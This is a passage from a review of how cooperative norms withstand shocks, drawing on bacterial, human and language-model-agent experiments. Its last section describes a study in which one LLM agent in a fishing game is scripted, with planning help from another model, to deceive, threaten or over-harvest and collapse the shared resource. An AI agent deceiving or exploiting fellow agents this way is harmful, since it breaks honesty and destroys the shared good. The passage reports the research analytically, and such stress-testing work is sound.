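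Influence may also fade with distance. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people decide how much to contribute to projects shared with five neighbours. They planted players who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People raised or lowered their contributions in response, but the benefits of the planted players' generosity did not spread beyond direct neighbours. If each person matches only a fifth of a neighbour's change, someone two steps away changes by about a twenty-fifth as much, which would be hard to detect. An infection model that treats people as either infected or not would not capture this weakening.

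Deliberate retaliation is perhaps the most serious problem for the analogy. Jordan and colleagues suggest that defection spread so consistently in their game because people wanted to retaliate against defectors. An observer would count each retaliation as a new infection, although the person retaliating may be trying to enforce the norm. Kandori's contagious punishment is an extreme case, because the threat of a full outbreak deters cheating.

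Partial tolerance can limit retaliation. In the earlier example from Heller and Mohlin's model, it kept *R* at about one half, so each initial defection led to about two in total, including the first. Reducing *R* further would better protect cooperation from accidental defections, but it could encourage deliberate ones.

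## Experiments with cooperating bacteria

A cooperating bacterium makes something that its neighbours can use and grows more slowly as a result. Its descendants inherit the behaviour unless a mutation switches it off. Defectors spread by outgrowing cooperators, and bacterial cooperation usually involves neither retaliation nor imitation.

Bacteria are useful for studying disruption because experimenters can decide how often to disturb a population and how many cells survive, then follow the effects over many generations. If one cell in a thousand survives, the population must double about ten times to regain its size, which can take only days. In *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019) point out that bacteria outside the laboratory go through similar cycles, as groups form from a few cells, grow into billions and disappear.

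### Why cooperation peaked at an intermediate frequency

The main experiments used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a species that quickly runs short of oxygen in a still vial of broth. Some cells make extra cellulose, which holds them together in a mat (a biofilm) at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Mutants that stop making cellulose grow faster and can still live in the mat, but they weaken it. To disturb a population, the experimenters mixed it thoroughly and moved a small sample to fresh broth.

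In 2007, Michael Brockhurst, Angus Buckling and Andy Gardner varied how often such disturbances occurred. The share of biofilm-forming cells was highest at an intermediate frequency. When disturbances were rare, most bacteria lived in the biofilm, but more of them were defectors. When disturbances were frequent, many bacteria lived outside the biofilm, which suggests that joining it brought little benefit.

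Cooperation was therefore low when disturbances were very rare, because defectors had time to multiply, and when they were very frequent, because the population stayed too sparse for cooperation to be beneficial. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, note that a well-developed biofilm takes two to three days to form in rich broth, so a population disturbed every day would hardly ever have one.

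This differs from the one-variable calculation of the resilience boundary, in which a longer gap between shocks could never do harm. That calculation left out the defectors that arise and spread between shocks.

The best frequency also depends on food. Brockhurst and colleagues grew biofilm-forming strains at five concentrations of broth for 16 days, and the share of cooperators rose with the concentration. To find out why, they grew both types in shaken tubes, where no biofilm could form and making cellulose only slowed growth. Cooperators came closer to matching the defectors' growth when food was plentiful, so cooperating held them back less.

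In 2010, Brockhurst and other researchers varied both food and disturbance frequency. When food was more plentiful, cooperation peaked at a higher disturbance frequency. This could be because a well-fed population would regrow faster and so need less time to become dense enough for a biofilm.

In one experiment with plentiful food, frequent disturbance hindered biofilm formers instead of helping them. In *Disturbance-mediated invasions are dependent on community resource abundance*, Lear, Padfield and colleagues (2022) killed 99% of each population every 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days and added cells of one type every four days. When food was plentiful, frequent disturbance hindered added cells that formed biofilms and helped those that did not. When food was scarce, it hindered added cells that did not form biofilms and had no clear effect on those that did.

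These populations began with cells that did not form biofilms, and added cells of that type mostly grow in the broth. The experiment therefore measured how well newcomers established themselves, not how well an established group of cooperators resisted defectors.

### How many cells survive each disturbance

Disturbances can protect cooperation partly because they cause population bottlenecks, in which only a few cells survive to start the next population. To test this, Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, disturbed every population once every four days, a frequency that had favoured cooperation in the earlier experiment. The number of cells that survived each disturbance ranged from a thousand to 100 million across six treatments, each applied to four populations founded by different biofilm-forming strains.

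After 16 days, defectors were more common where more cells had survived each disturbance. The effect was statistically significant but modest. The number of surviving cells accounted for about 15% of the variation between populations, and the founding strain for about 34%. Final population size did not differ significantly between treatments, so four days seem to have been long enough for even the smallest samples to recover, which took about 20 doublings.

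Biologists usually explain such results with Hamilton's rule, under which cooperation spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the fitness the cooperator loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their genetic relatedness. A population that regrows from a few cells consists of close relatives, so more of the benefit of cooperation goes to other cooperators.

Chance is part of the explanation. If one cell in 1,000 is a defector, a random sample of 1,000 cells contains no defectors about 37% of the time. If one cell in 100 is a defector, this happens in only about one in 23,000 samples. A sample of 100 million cells would almost always include some defectors. A bottleneck can therefore remove all defectors only if it is narrow and comes while they are still rare, so the effects of bottleneck size and frequency depend on each other.

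In the earlier model of a norm, one large loss did more harm than several small ones that together removed as many cooperators. Among these bacteria, larger losses favoured cooperation because they also removed defectors, and the population had time to regrow.

Experimenters therefore need to vary frequency and mortality separately. Killing 90% of cells every four days and killing 99% every eight days require the same average growth rate, but ten times as many cells survive each disturbance in the first case. *Diversity-disturbance relationships* (Hall, Miller and colleagues, 2012) varied both in microbial populations. Depending on the combination, diversity rose steadily with disturbance, peaked in the middle or hardly changed. The study measured diversity, not cooperation, but an experiment on cooperation that varied only frequency or only mortality could also be misleading.

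### How separate groups protect cooperators

A bottleneck leaves some groups with fewer defectors than before and others with more, without favouring cooperators on average. Cooperators gain an overall advantage if the groups with fewer defectors then grow larger and contribute more cells to the next generation.

Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015), in *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*, modelled a population of cooperators and defectors that repeatedly splits at random into small groups, which grow separately for a fixed time and then merge. In their main example, cooperating slows a cell's division by 10%, but a group of cooperators grows to 9.9 times the size of a group of defectors.

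If the groups stay apart for a long time, defectors take over nearly every mixed group, and cooperators survive only in groups that had no defectors to begin with. Let *x* be the share of cooperators before the split and *n* the average number of founders per group. The chance that a group starts with cooperators alone is

*P* = (e^(*nx*) − 1)/(e^*n* − 1),

and the share of cooperators after the groups merge is

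*x*′ = 9.9*P*/(9.9*P* + 1 − *P*).

Cooperation spreads when *x*′ is greater than *x*. The table shows the tipping threshold calculated from these formulas.

| Average number of founders per group | Share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread |
|---|---|
| 3 | Any |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 6 | 78% |

One extra founder per group can more than double the threshold, because groups without defectors become much rarer.

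The outcome also depends on the time between mergers. With four founders per group on average, cooperators take over from any starting share if the groups merge every 1.5 time units, where one unit is roughly the time a cell takes to divide in a group of defectors. At 5.5 units, a population with few cooperators settles into a mixture of both types. If the groups stay apart much longer, cooperators die out unless they start above the 26% threshold.

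Longer gaps between disturbances hurt cooperators because groups with many cooperators grow fastest at first. Once those groups approach their maximum size, that advantage ends, but defectors keep gaining within each mixed group. The model does not explain why very frequent disturbance harms cooperation, since it assumes that cooperation works equally well at any density. It also does not directly describe Brockhurst's vials, which never merged.

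### Disturbances that only cooperators survive

Bacteria in the biofilm experiments could live without cooperating, but where survival depends on cooperation, defectors can destroy the whole population. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on a protein that the cells had to digest with shared enzymes. A pump replaced 12% of the culture with fresh medium every hour, so the cells had to double about every six hours to maintain their numbers.

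Two populations of cooperators stayed dense for about eight days. When the researchers included mutants that did not make the enzymes, three of four populations collapsed completely. The outflow removed cells steadily but never reduced the population to a few survivors, so it was unlikely to eliminate the mutants by chance. The biofilm experiments used a different species and form of cooperation, so the comparison doesn't prove that occasional large losses would have saved these populations.

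Defectors can also make a single shock fatal. In the yeast experiments described earlier, cooperators made up only about 9% of the cells once a mixed population had settled. The cultures were normally diluted 667-fold every day. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* reports that after a single day of 32,000-fold dilution, all six cultures of cooperators recovered, while all six mixed cultures died out. Based on tests of ten shock sizes, the paper estimates that the mixed cultures were about five times less resilient.

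Mixed cultures also survived a lasting increase in dilution more often when it happened in stages. When the researchers raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When they kept the cultures at 1,333-fold for ten days in between, all six survived. The pause gave each culture time to settle into a new mix of cooperators and defectors. Cultures containing only cooperators survived both schedules.

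In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. They found that a population crash caused by defectors could act as a bottleneck and help rescue cooperation, provided that the compound was essential and space limited how the cells interacted.

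### Disturbance without defectors

In *Cooperation and competition shape ecological resistance during periodic spatial disturbance*, Wilson, Lopatkin and colleagues (2017) found that shaking at an intermediate frequency could also impair cooperation. They engineered *Escherichia coli* to produce a toxin and a chemical signal. If enough of the signal built up, the cells made an antidote. Populations that started too sparse died, and the researchers measured cooperation by the minimum starting density needed for survival. Without shaking, populations starting at roughly 50,000 cells per millilitre or fewer died out.

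The researchers then shook the bacteria for ten seconds at a time, between 1 and 12 times an hour, for two days. In liquid, 3 or 6 shakes an hour raised the minimum density, so cooperation became harder. In a medium slightly thickened with agar, the same frequencies made little difference, and in a thicker one they lowered the minimum. At 1, 9 or 12 shakes an hour, the minimum was about the same in all three media.

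Wilson and colleagues attribute these results to a trade-off between signal and food. Cells packed together share more of the signal but compete for nutrients, whereas scattered cells grow faster but receive less signal. According to their model, rare shaking leaves the cells clustered, and frequent shaking scatters enough of them for faster growth to make up for the weaker signal. At intermediate frequencies, the loss of signal outweighed the gain in growth in liquid, while in the thickest medium most cells stayed clustered and a few reached fresh food.

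This does not contradict the biofilm experiments, because the disturbances worked differently. Brockhurst's disturbances killed most of the population, which could remove defectors, and the populations had 16 days to evolve. Wilson's shaking moved cells without killing them, and the populations had no defectors. "Intermediate" also meant once every four days for Brockhurst and once every 10 or 20 minutes for Wilson. The word only describes a position within the range tested, so it does not identify a frequency that would suit other populations.

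### What applies to other populations

Recovery time matters wherever cooperation takes a while to produce benefits. If a disturbance interrupts a biofilm before it has formed, the bacteria that used resources to build it gain little evolutionary advantage. Cooperation could also bring little benefit to a group of people or programs whose joint projects always end before they produce anything, even if nobody cheats.

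The minimum density of cooperators also matters. Twenty cooperators in one team may achieve what the same twenty could not if they were scattered across a large population. If so, the total number of cooperators would be a poor measure of how close the population is to collapse.

Separating any population into groups can limit the damage from defectors, but that alone does not make cooperation spread. In Melbinger and colleagues' model, cooperative groups also had to produce more of the next generation. Among people or programs, successful groups might gain a similar advantage if other groups copied them or an operator gave them more resources. That advantage would disappear if every group kept the same size and influence regardless of its results.

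Bacterial experiments provide much less evidence about how a norm recovers through its members' decisions. Complaints or refusals to deal with a defecting cell do not make it cooperate again. Some bacteria release toxins that harm defectors, as Lynn and colleagues note, but this requires no shared expectation about how cells should behave. Relatedness also explains why cells benefit from helping their neighbours, and it has no direct equivalent among unrelated people who agree on a catch limit.

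Bacteria and people may differ most in what happens after a bottleneck. The descendants of surviving bacterial cooperators cooperate from birth, so a population can lose 99.9% of its cells and keep its cooperative behaviour. A group of people that lost 99.9% of its members would have to teach the norm to almost everyone who replaced them. Software agents could resemble either, depending on whether an operator replaces lost agents with copies of the survivors or with new agents that have not learned the norm.

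## Experiments with groups of people

People can abandon a norm and return to it without any change in the group's membership. Experimenters have studied this by planting people who refuse to conform, changing what members prefer, and replacing members with newcomers. Most of these experiments measure how many disruptors it takes to overturn a norm or convention, not how often a group can withstand disruption. The disruptors usually arrive once and stay to the end, so the group has no undisturbed period in which to recover. The apple-tree game mentioned earlier, which compared people with language models under repeated shocks, is an exception.

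### Overturning a naming convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members paired up at random, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. Each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. People saw only their current partner's choice and did not know the group's size, yet every group soon settled on one name.

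A committed minority of planted participants then began using a different name and kept using it until the end. Each of five trials compared a group whose minority was smaller than 25% with a group whose minority was 25% or larger. In the groups with smaller minorities, people who tried the new name eventually went back to the old one, and on average only 6% of ordinary members were using the new name in the final round. In the groups with larger minorities, between 72% and 100% of ordinary members adopted the new name. In one trial, one extra planted participant was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

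The 25% figure is approximate. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in between. Centola and colleagues also stress that they do not expect the same threshold to apply to all conventions.

The experiment varied only the size of the minority. Individual converts returned to the old name while the minority was still there, which is a form of recovery. But the minority never left, so the experiment does not show how long it had to stay, or whether any group would have returned to its old name if the minority had left. A converted group would have had little reason to return, since anyone who went back alone would have lost 10 cents in almost every round.

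### Why models disagree about the critical share

In an influential earlier model, the critical share was only about 10%. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), each agent knows one or both of two names. A speaker randomly picks a name from its list and says it to a listener. A listener that does not know the name adds it to its own list. If the listener already knows the name, both agents forget the other one. Committed agents never change their lists.

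In a very large population, Xie and colleagues' formula gives a critical share of 9.8%. Just below that level, about 65% still know only the old name, so the convention looks fairly secure, but just above it everyone adopts the new name. The time needed for everyone to switch grows only logarithmically with population size above the threshold, but exponentially below it.

The people in the naming experiment were harder to convert than these agents. Centola and colleagues assumed instead that people remember the last *M* names they heard and use the most common one. With *M* = 12, this model correctly predicted about 80% of people's choices.

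The critical share for any memory length follows from a method in Wyse and Foxall (2024), *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*. Let *r* be the new name's share of all the names that agents speak. Let Φ(*r*) be the chance that an ordinary agent then uses the new name, choosing at random if its memory contains both names equally often. If a share *C* of the population is committed, the new name's share moves towards *C* + (1 − *C*)Φ(*r*). It keeps growing only if this is larger than *r*, so the minority wins if

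*C* > [*r* − Φ(*r*)] / [1 − Φ(*r*)] for every *r* below 1.

With a memory of three names, Φ(*r*) is 3*r*² − 2*r*³. The right-hand side is then largest at *r* = 1/4, where it equals 1/9, so any minority above 11% succeeds. The table gives the same calculation for other memory lengths.

| Names remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | 39% |

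A longer memory protects the convention because a few chance meetings with committed agents do not make up most of what an agent remembers. The result for 12 names matches the 24.2% that Centola and colleagues found in simulations of large populations.

The critical share also depends on which name agents prefer. In simulations in the experiment's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), a committed minority of less than 10% was enough to change the norm when matching on the new name had twice the payoff of matching on the old one. If the old name has twice the payoff instead, the calculation above gives a critical share of about 43% for a memory of 12.

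Small changes to the rules can also move the threshold. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) finds that Xie and colleagues' threshold falls from about 10% to 7% if only listeners update their lists. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold ranges from 10% to 40% if some agents are more committed than others. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports that one committed agent among 327 overturned a convention in a simulation based on contacts in a French high school. The agents met in groups of up to five and did not always accept the name their group had agreed on.

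The threshold also depends on how much time the minority has. In the model by Centola and colleagues, even a tiny minority eventually wins in any finite population, though this may take an extremely long time. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents that moved around a network in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*. In many of their set-ups the minority always won eventually, so they studied how long it took. Movement sped up the change more than any other factor.

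The experiment did not test brief attacks, but the memory model gives a rough idea of how often a convention could withstand them. Suppose people remember the names from their last 12 rounds, and planted participants use the new name for four rounds at a time and then leave. If at least seven rounds separate the attacks, nobody ever remembers more than five uses of the new name, so nobody switches. If only five rounds separate them, some people could remember seven uses and switch.

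In this model, brief attacks do less harm than steady pressure. Planted participants could make up 90% of the group during each four-round attack and still fail if the gaps between attacks lasted seven rounds. They would average about a third of the group over time, whereas a constant share of a quarter succeeds. In the earlier model of cooperation, large, rare shocks did more harm than small, frequent ones. The results differ because memory delays people's response in this model, while the earlier model's shocks turned cooperators into defectors at once. Real people might notice a sudden change and switch sooner than the memory model predicts.

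### When the old behaviour stops being worthwhile

In the naming experiment, neither name was better than the other. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied what happens when a group's established behaviour gradually becomes worse than the alternative. They recruited 1,020 students for 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, members were paired at random and chose blue or green.

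At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. After that, each member had some chance in each period of starting to earn more from green, and eventually the whole group would have been better off with green. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had chosen the less popular colour, so the first people to try green lost the most.

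Let *b* be the extra earnings from the preferred colour, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of people who choose green. If the penalty is proportional to the number of people who choose the other colour, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² for choosing green and *pq*² for choosing blue. For someone who prefers green, switching pays when *b* is larger than the difference between the two, which is *p*(1 − 2*q*). The tipping threshold is therefore

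*q* = 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

Andreoni and colleagues varied *b* and *p* to produce thresholds of 23%, 30% and 43%. They also let some groups set their own penalties and tried several ways of encouraging change in groups with a 43% threshold.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Standard | 43% | 0 of 6 |
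| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early adopters | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The researchers' model predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35%. It correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows and for all ten groups in the naming experiment.

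Five of the six groups that held a poll abandoned blue, compared with none in the standard condition, even though the poll changed nobody's payoffs. A group's stability can therefore depend heavily on what members believe about one another. If the same is true of a cooperative norm, public news that many members are ready to defect could do more damage than the defections themselves. Faster feedback did not help green spread, perhaps because people thinking of switching first could quickly see that almost everyone else was still choosing blue.

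Groups that set their own penalties tended to raise them over time, which made change harder. Members were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot of money through mismatches. People who have just suffered disorder may therefore defend an established behaviour more strongly, even when it no longer benefits them.

The disturbance in this experiment was a gradual, permanent change in preferences, so the researchers could not observe whether blue would have recovered if preferences had changed back. As in the naming experiment, anyone who deviated alone lost money, so these thresholds are a poor guide to how many defectors a cooperative norm can withstand.

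### Cooperators who refuse to defect first

Cooperation can also break down without planted defectors. In games with a known end, the late breakdown can, in theory, spread to earlier rounds. If both players expect defection in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reviewed decades of experiments and described the evidence on whether cooperation declines with experience as inconclusive. One difficulty is that defection may take longer to spread to earlier rounds than an ordinary laboratory session lasts.

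In August 2015, 113 people began an online experiment. On each of 20 consecutive weekdays, they played 20 ten-round games with anonymous, randomly chosen partners. The payoffs correspond to *g* = *l* = 1. The 94 people who completed the experiment played about 375 games each.

Players defected earlier and earlier during the first week, as the theory predicts, but from day 7 onwards the round in which someone first defected hardly changed from day to day. The overall cooperation rate stayed above 84% throughout the experiment.

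A minority of steadfast cooperators seems to have stopped the unravelling. In the stable period, 36 of the 94 players (38%) played at least 80% of their games by cooperating until their partner defected. They kept this up even though they earned less than the other players on every day after the first. The other 58 cooperated for most of each game and then defected near the end.

The steadfast players gave the others a reason to wait. Suppose that a share α of players are steadfast and that everyone else always defects. A player who also always defects earns 2 in total from a steadfast partner, all of it in the first round, and nothing from a defector. A player who plans to cooperate until round ten earns 11 from a steadfast partner and loses 1 to a defector. Waiting is better when

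11α − (1 − α) > 2α,

which means that α must be above 10%. This is close to the threshold of 11% calculated earlier for an indefinitely repeated game with the same payoffs and an average length of ten rounds.

The simulations that accompanied the experiment produced similar results. Agents learned from their past opponents which strategies were common and usually chose a profitable reply. Without steadfast cooperators, defection spread back to the first round over 400 games. When 40% of agents were steadfast, unravelling stopped after 100 to 150 games, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games, ten times the length of the experiment. Unravelling changed from complete to partial when about 10% of agents were steadfast.

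If that model is right, the real group had nearly four times as many steadfast cooperators as it needed to prevent cooperation from unravelling completely. But the experimenters did not vary the number of steadfast cooperators in the real group, so only the simulations support the 10% figure. The simulated agents stayed steadfast however often others exploited them, while some real players began as cooperators and gave up after repeated exploitation. A single day's session would therefore have overestimated how many people were steadfast.

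Cooperation did recover repeatedly during the experiment. Within a day, cooperation in the last two rounds fell slightly from one game to the next. By the first game of the next day, it had risen by about 17 percentage points in round nine and 14 in round ten. A break therefore undid much of the day's decline, although the reason is unclear. Every break lasted at least a day, so the experiment did not test whether a shorter one would have the same effect.

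### Replacing members one at a time

The month-long experiment did not replace people who dropped out. Duffy and Lafky (2015) tested the effect of turnover in *Birth, death and public good provision*, using groups of four students who shared a public fund. Each student received 100 tokens per period. A student earned 10 cents for each token they kept, and each token put in the fund paid 4 cents to all four members. Each student earned $16 if everyone contributed everything and $10 if everyone kept everything, but a student always gained 6 cents by keeping a token instead of contributing it.

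Eight groups kept the same members for 12 periods. Eight others ran for 36 periods, with a newcomer replacing one member every three periods. Nobody played for more than 12 periods, and newcomers did not learn what the group had contributed before they arrived.

| | Fixed groups | Groups with turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in period 1 | 49% | 44% |
| Contribution in period 12 | 5% | 26% |
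| Contribution in period 27 | – | 21% |
| Contribution in period 36 | – | 11% |
| Average over all periods | 23% | 26% |

Contributions fell by about 2.9 percentage points per period in fixed groups, but turnover slowed the decline to about 0.7 points. By period 36, contributions in the groups with turnover were no longer significantly higher than those in the fixed groups at the end of their 12 periods.

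Newcomers helped because they were optimistic. No matter when they joined, they expected the group to contribute about half its tokens, and in their first two periods they contributed more than the other members. Longer-standing members also kept contributing more than people in fixed groups did, giving 16% of their tokens in their twelfth and last period, compared with 5% in fixed groups. They responded to what others had contributed in the previous two periods, though they did not suddenly contribute more when a newcomer arrived. Duffy and Lafky suggest that longer-standing members were returning the newcomers' generosity.

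Staggered departures may also have helped. In a fixed group, everyone knows that all the others are about to leave too, whereas a member who leaves a group with turnover usually leaves behind three people who still have a reason to cooperate. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of generous newcomers because it changed both at once.

The earlier calculation assumed that newcomers defect until they learn the norm, but these newcomers behaved very differently. How realistic that assumption is probably depends on the group. Students who know nothing about a group may raise contributions that have been declining, but might lower them if the group already contributes everything.

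Duffy and Lafky tested only one replacement rate and left others to future research. They note that very fast turnover would resemble a series of single meetings between strangers, while very slow turnover would resemble a fixed group. If newcomers always started at about 44%, replacing everyone in every period might keep contributions near that level indefinitely. But the group would have no cooperative norm, because nobody would stay long enough to respond to a violation. Steady cooperation can therefore come from a supply of optimistic newcomers as well as from a norm.

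### Growing a group without losing its standards

Newcomers can also pose a threat when they enlarge a group instead of replacing members. Weber (2006) studied this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* using the minimum-effort game, in which everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort anyone makes. When all the others make a high effort, nobody gains by making less, so a high-effort group follows a convention in the sense used here. But one careless or doubtful member is enough to waste everyone else's effort.

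Large groups find this game very difficult. If each member independently has a 95% chance of making a full effort, a group of two succeeds 90% of the time, but a group of 20 succeeds only 36% of the time. Members who expect failure have good reason to reduce their effort. In the earlier experiments that Weber reviews, groups that started large never coordinated efficiently.

Weber found that large groups could coordinate if they started small and grew. Small groups first established a high level of effort, and newcomers who knew the group's history then joined. Slow growth makes a group more likely to keep its high effort, probably because existing members have less to fear from a single newcomer, and the newcomer can see that high effort has worked so far.

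Knowing a group's history helps newcomers cooperate only if the group has cooperated well. Weber's newcomers learned that others had made a high effort, which gave them a reason to do the same. Duffy and Lafky's newcomers joined groups whose contributions were falling, and not knowing this may have kept them generous for longer. A community that wants to preserve a strong norm should probably show newcomers its record, but one trying to revive a weak norm might do better to withhold it.

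In these experiments, the disturbance was the arrival of new members, and the main outcome was whether the group kept its standards as it grew. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) come closer to observing recovery. They let people leave their groups and let groups merge, in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups formed in most of the communities.

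These groups grew from small ones whose members made the maximum effort and seemed to trust one another not to panic when effort occasionally dipped. People who at first doubted the norm eventually followed it. As in the models of imperfect records, tolerance of occasional lapses may have kept single mistakes from setting off a general decline.

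## Experiments with language-model agents in social dilemmas

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (December 2025), which compared people with language-model agents in an apple-tree game, is one of the few studies to vary both the number and severity of shocks.

### Repeated shocks in an orchard

Players move around a grid with six trees, which hold up to 64 apples in total, and try to collect as many apples as they can. Apples regrow at a rate that depends on how many remain on the tree, but a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good. Each player gains by taking the last apple before somebody else does, although everyone then loses the tree.

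The researchers disturbed every game in two ways. A bot over-harvested throughout, and one, two or three shocks removed apples. In each shock, every apple disappeared with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, except on trees that had only one left. Every group played all nine combinations of the number and severity of shocks.

In the groups of language-model agents, software described each agent's surroundings in words and GPT-4 chose its actions. After each game, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and carried the lessons into the next game. They could learn from experience only through these notes, because the model itself did not change. Some groups could communicate, people by voice and agents in messages of up to 50 words.

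People stayed resilient in all nine games, and exchanging messages helped them only slightly. GPT-4 groups that could not exchange messages did much worse as shocks became more frequent and severe. Those that could coped well with several of the intermediate combinations and failed mainly when shocks were both frequent and severe. People tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while GPT-4 agents tended to take it. Most messages from both people and GPT-4 agents described what the sender could see, and few proposed or reached an agreement, so people seem to have restrained themselves without negotiating a rule.

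Every group played the games in the same order, from a single mild shock to three severe ones. Players therefore had more experience by the time the shocks became severe, and this practice may have hidden some of the harm those shocks did to people. When silent human groups played a longer version, their one noticeable drop came with three mild shocks, and they did better in the harsher games that followed. The GPT-4 agents had the most notes when they faced the worst shocks, and those notes may have helped them or preserved bad habits. Giving different groups the games in different orders would separate the effect of severity from that of experience.

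The number of shocks is also an imperfect measure of their frequency. In an earlier version of the experiment, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues gave GPT-4 groups one shock in round 25, two in rounds 5 and 25, or three in rounds 5, 25 and 40. Groups with two shocks therefore also had their first shock 20 rounds earlier than groups with one. The researchers never changed the gap between shocks while keeping their number the same, so these results can't show how frequent shocks can be before cooperation collapses.

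### What the resilience score measures

Both studies score a group on four measures: apples, surviving trees, how equally players share the harvest, and how long they go without eating. In the 2024 definition, the score for one measure after one shock is

*J* = (*t* + *F*·*d* + *G*·*r*) / (*t* + *d* + *r*).

Here *t* is the time of the shock, *d* is the time from the shock to the lowest point, and *r* is the time from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period. *F* is the area under the group's curve during the decline, divided by the area under an undisturbed reference curve. *G* is the same ratio during the recovery. If the shock has no effect, *F*, *G* and *J* are all 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four measures, which gives extra weight to the worst.

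The formula printed in the 2025 study does not have this property because it adds up the ratio of the two curves over time without dividing by the length of the period. If a shock came at step 50 of a 250-step game and the lowest point at step 100, an unaffected group would score (50 + 50² + 150²)/250, or about 100 instead of 1. The reported results look like scores on the 2024 scale. For example, people who could talk scored above 0.79 in all the longer games. So the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not in the calculations.

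Even the correct formula can rank a group that loses everything above one that keeps most of its apples, because it counts the time before a shock as perfect performance. A group that loses everything at step 200 of 250 scores 0.80, while a group that suffers a shock at step 50 and then stays at 70% of its normal level scores only 0.76.

When there are several shocks, the 2024 method also gives a bonus for improvement, multiplying the average of two successive scores by one plus the change between them. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56. The researchers suggest that this bonus may be why some groups scored higher with three shocks than with two, so the higher scores are not good evidence that more frequent shocks made those groups sturdier.

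The gap between people and GPT-4 agents reflects everyday overharvesting as well as poor recovery, because the 2025 study measured all groups against one reference level. A group that normally strips the trees bare would score badly against that level even if the shocks made no difference. In 2024, each kind of group was instead compared with its own undisturbed games.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also tested how the length of a disturbance affects resilience, which few other studies have done. They added two over-harvesting bots in round 10 and removed them after 5, 10 or 15 rounds. Averaged over five games, resilience was lower the longer the bots stayed. In the example they show, the GPT-4 agents' stock of apples moved back towards its normal course after the bots left, while agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, kept harvesting at the same pace. The GPT-4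 agents scored higher than the trained agents after disturbances by bots but generally lower after sudden losses of apples, so a group's resilience to one kind of disturbance may be a poor predictor of its resilience to another.

### One greedy agent in a fishery

In the original GovSim experiment of 2024, the other agents once talked a profit-maximising newcomer into taking less. Later studies planted more determined over-users.

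In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four GovSim agents uncooperative. They tested six strategies: open greed, deception, threats, harsh punishment, grabbing resources first and panic buying. Before each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for the uncooperative agent and chose the most effective, then revised it after every round. The other agents had no such help. No agent's model changed during the game, so all the agents were following prompts and reacting to the conversation.

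The table shows how many of 12 rounds the shared resource lasted on average. The last column combines all six strategies.

| Model playing the agents | All cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models reliably conserved the resource when everyone was trying to cooperate. Mistral 7B groups used it up in the first round with or without a saboteur, so their results can't be used to measure resilience. Saboteurs who were openly greedy or grabbed first caused the fastest collapses. The resource lasted longer against deceivers, who depleted it more gradually, and against punishers, who overfished only after somebody else had broken the limit.

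The other agents might have been able to prevent the collapse by fishing less. In one of the sample plans, the greedy agent takes 25 tons a month, while the cooperative GPT agents took an average of 10 tons each. In the lake from the earlier example, catches of that size by one greedy agent and three cooperative ones would reduce the monthly stock from 100 tons to 90, 70, 30 and then zero. If the three had cut their catch to 8 tons each, the lake would have stayed full indefinitely.

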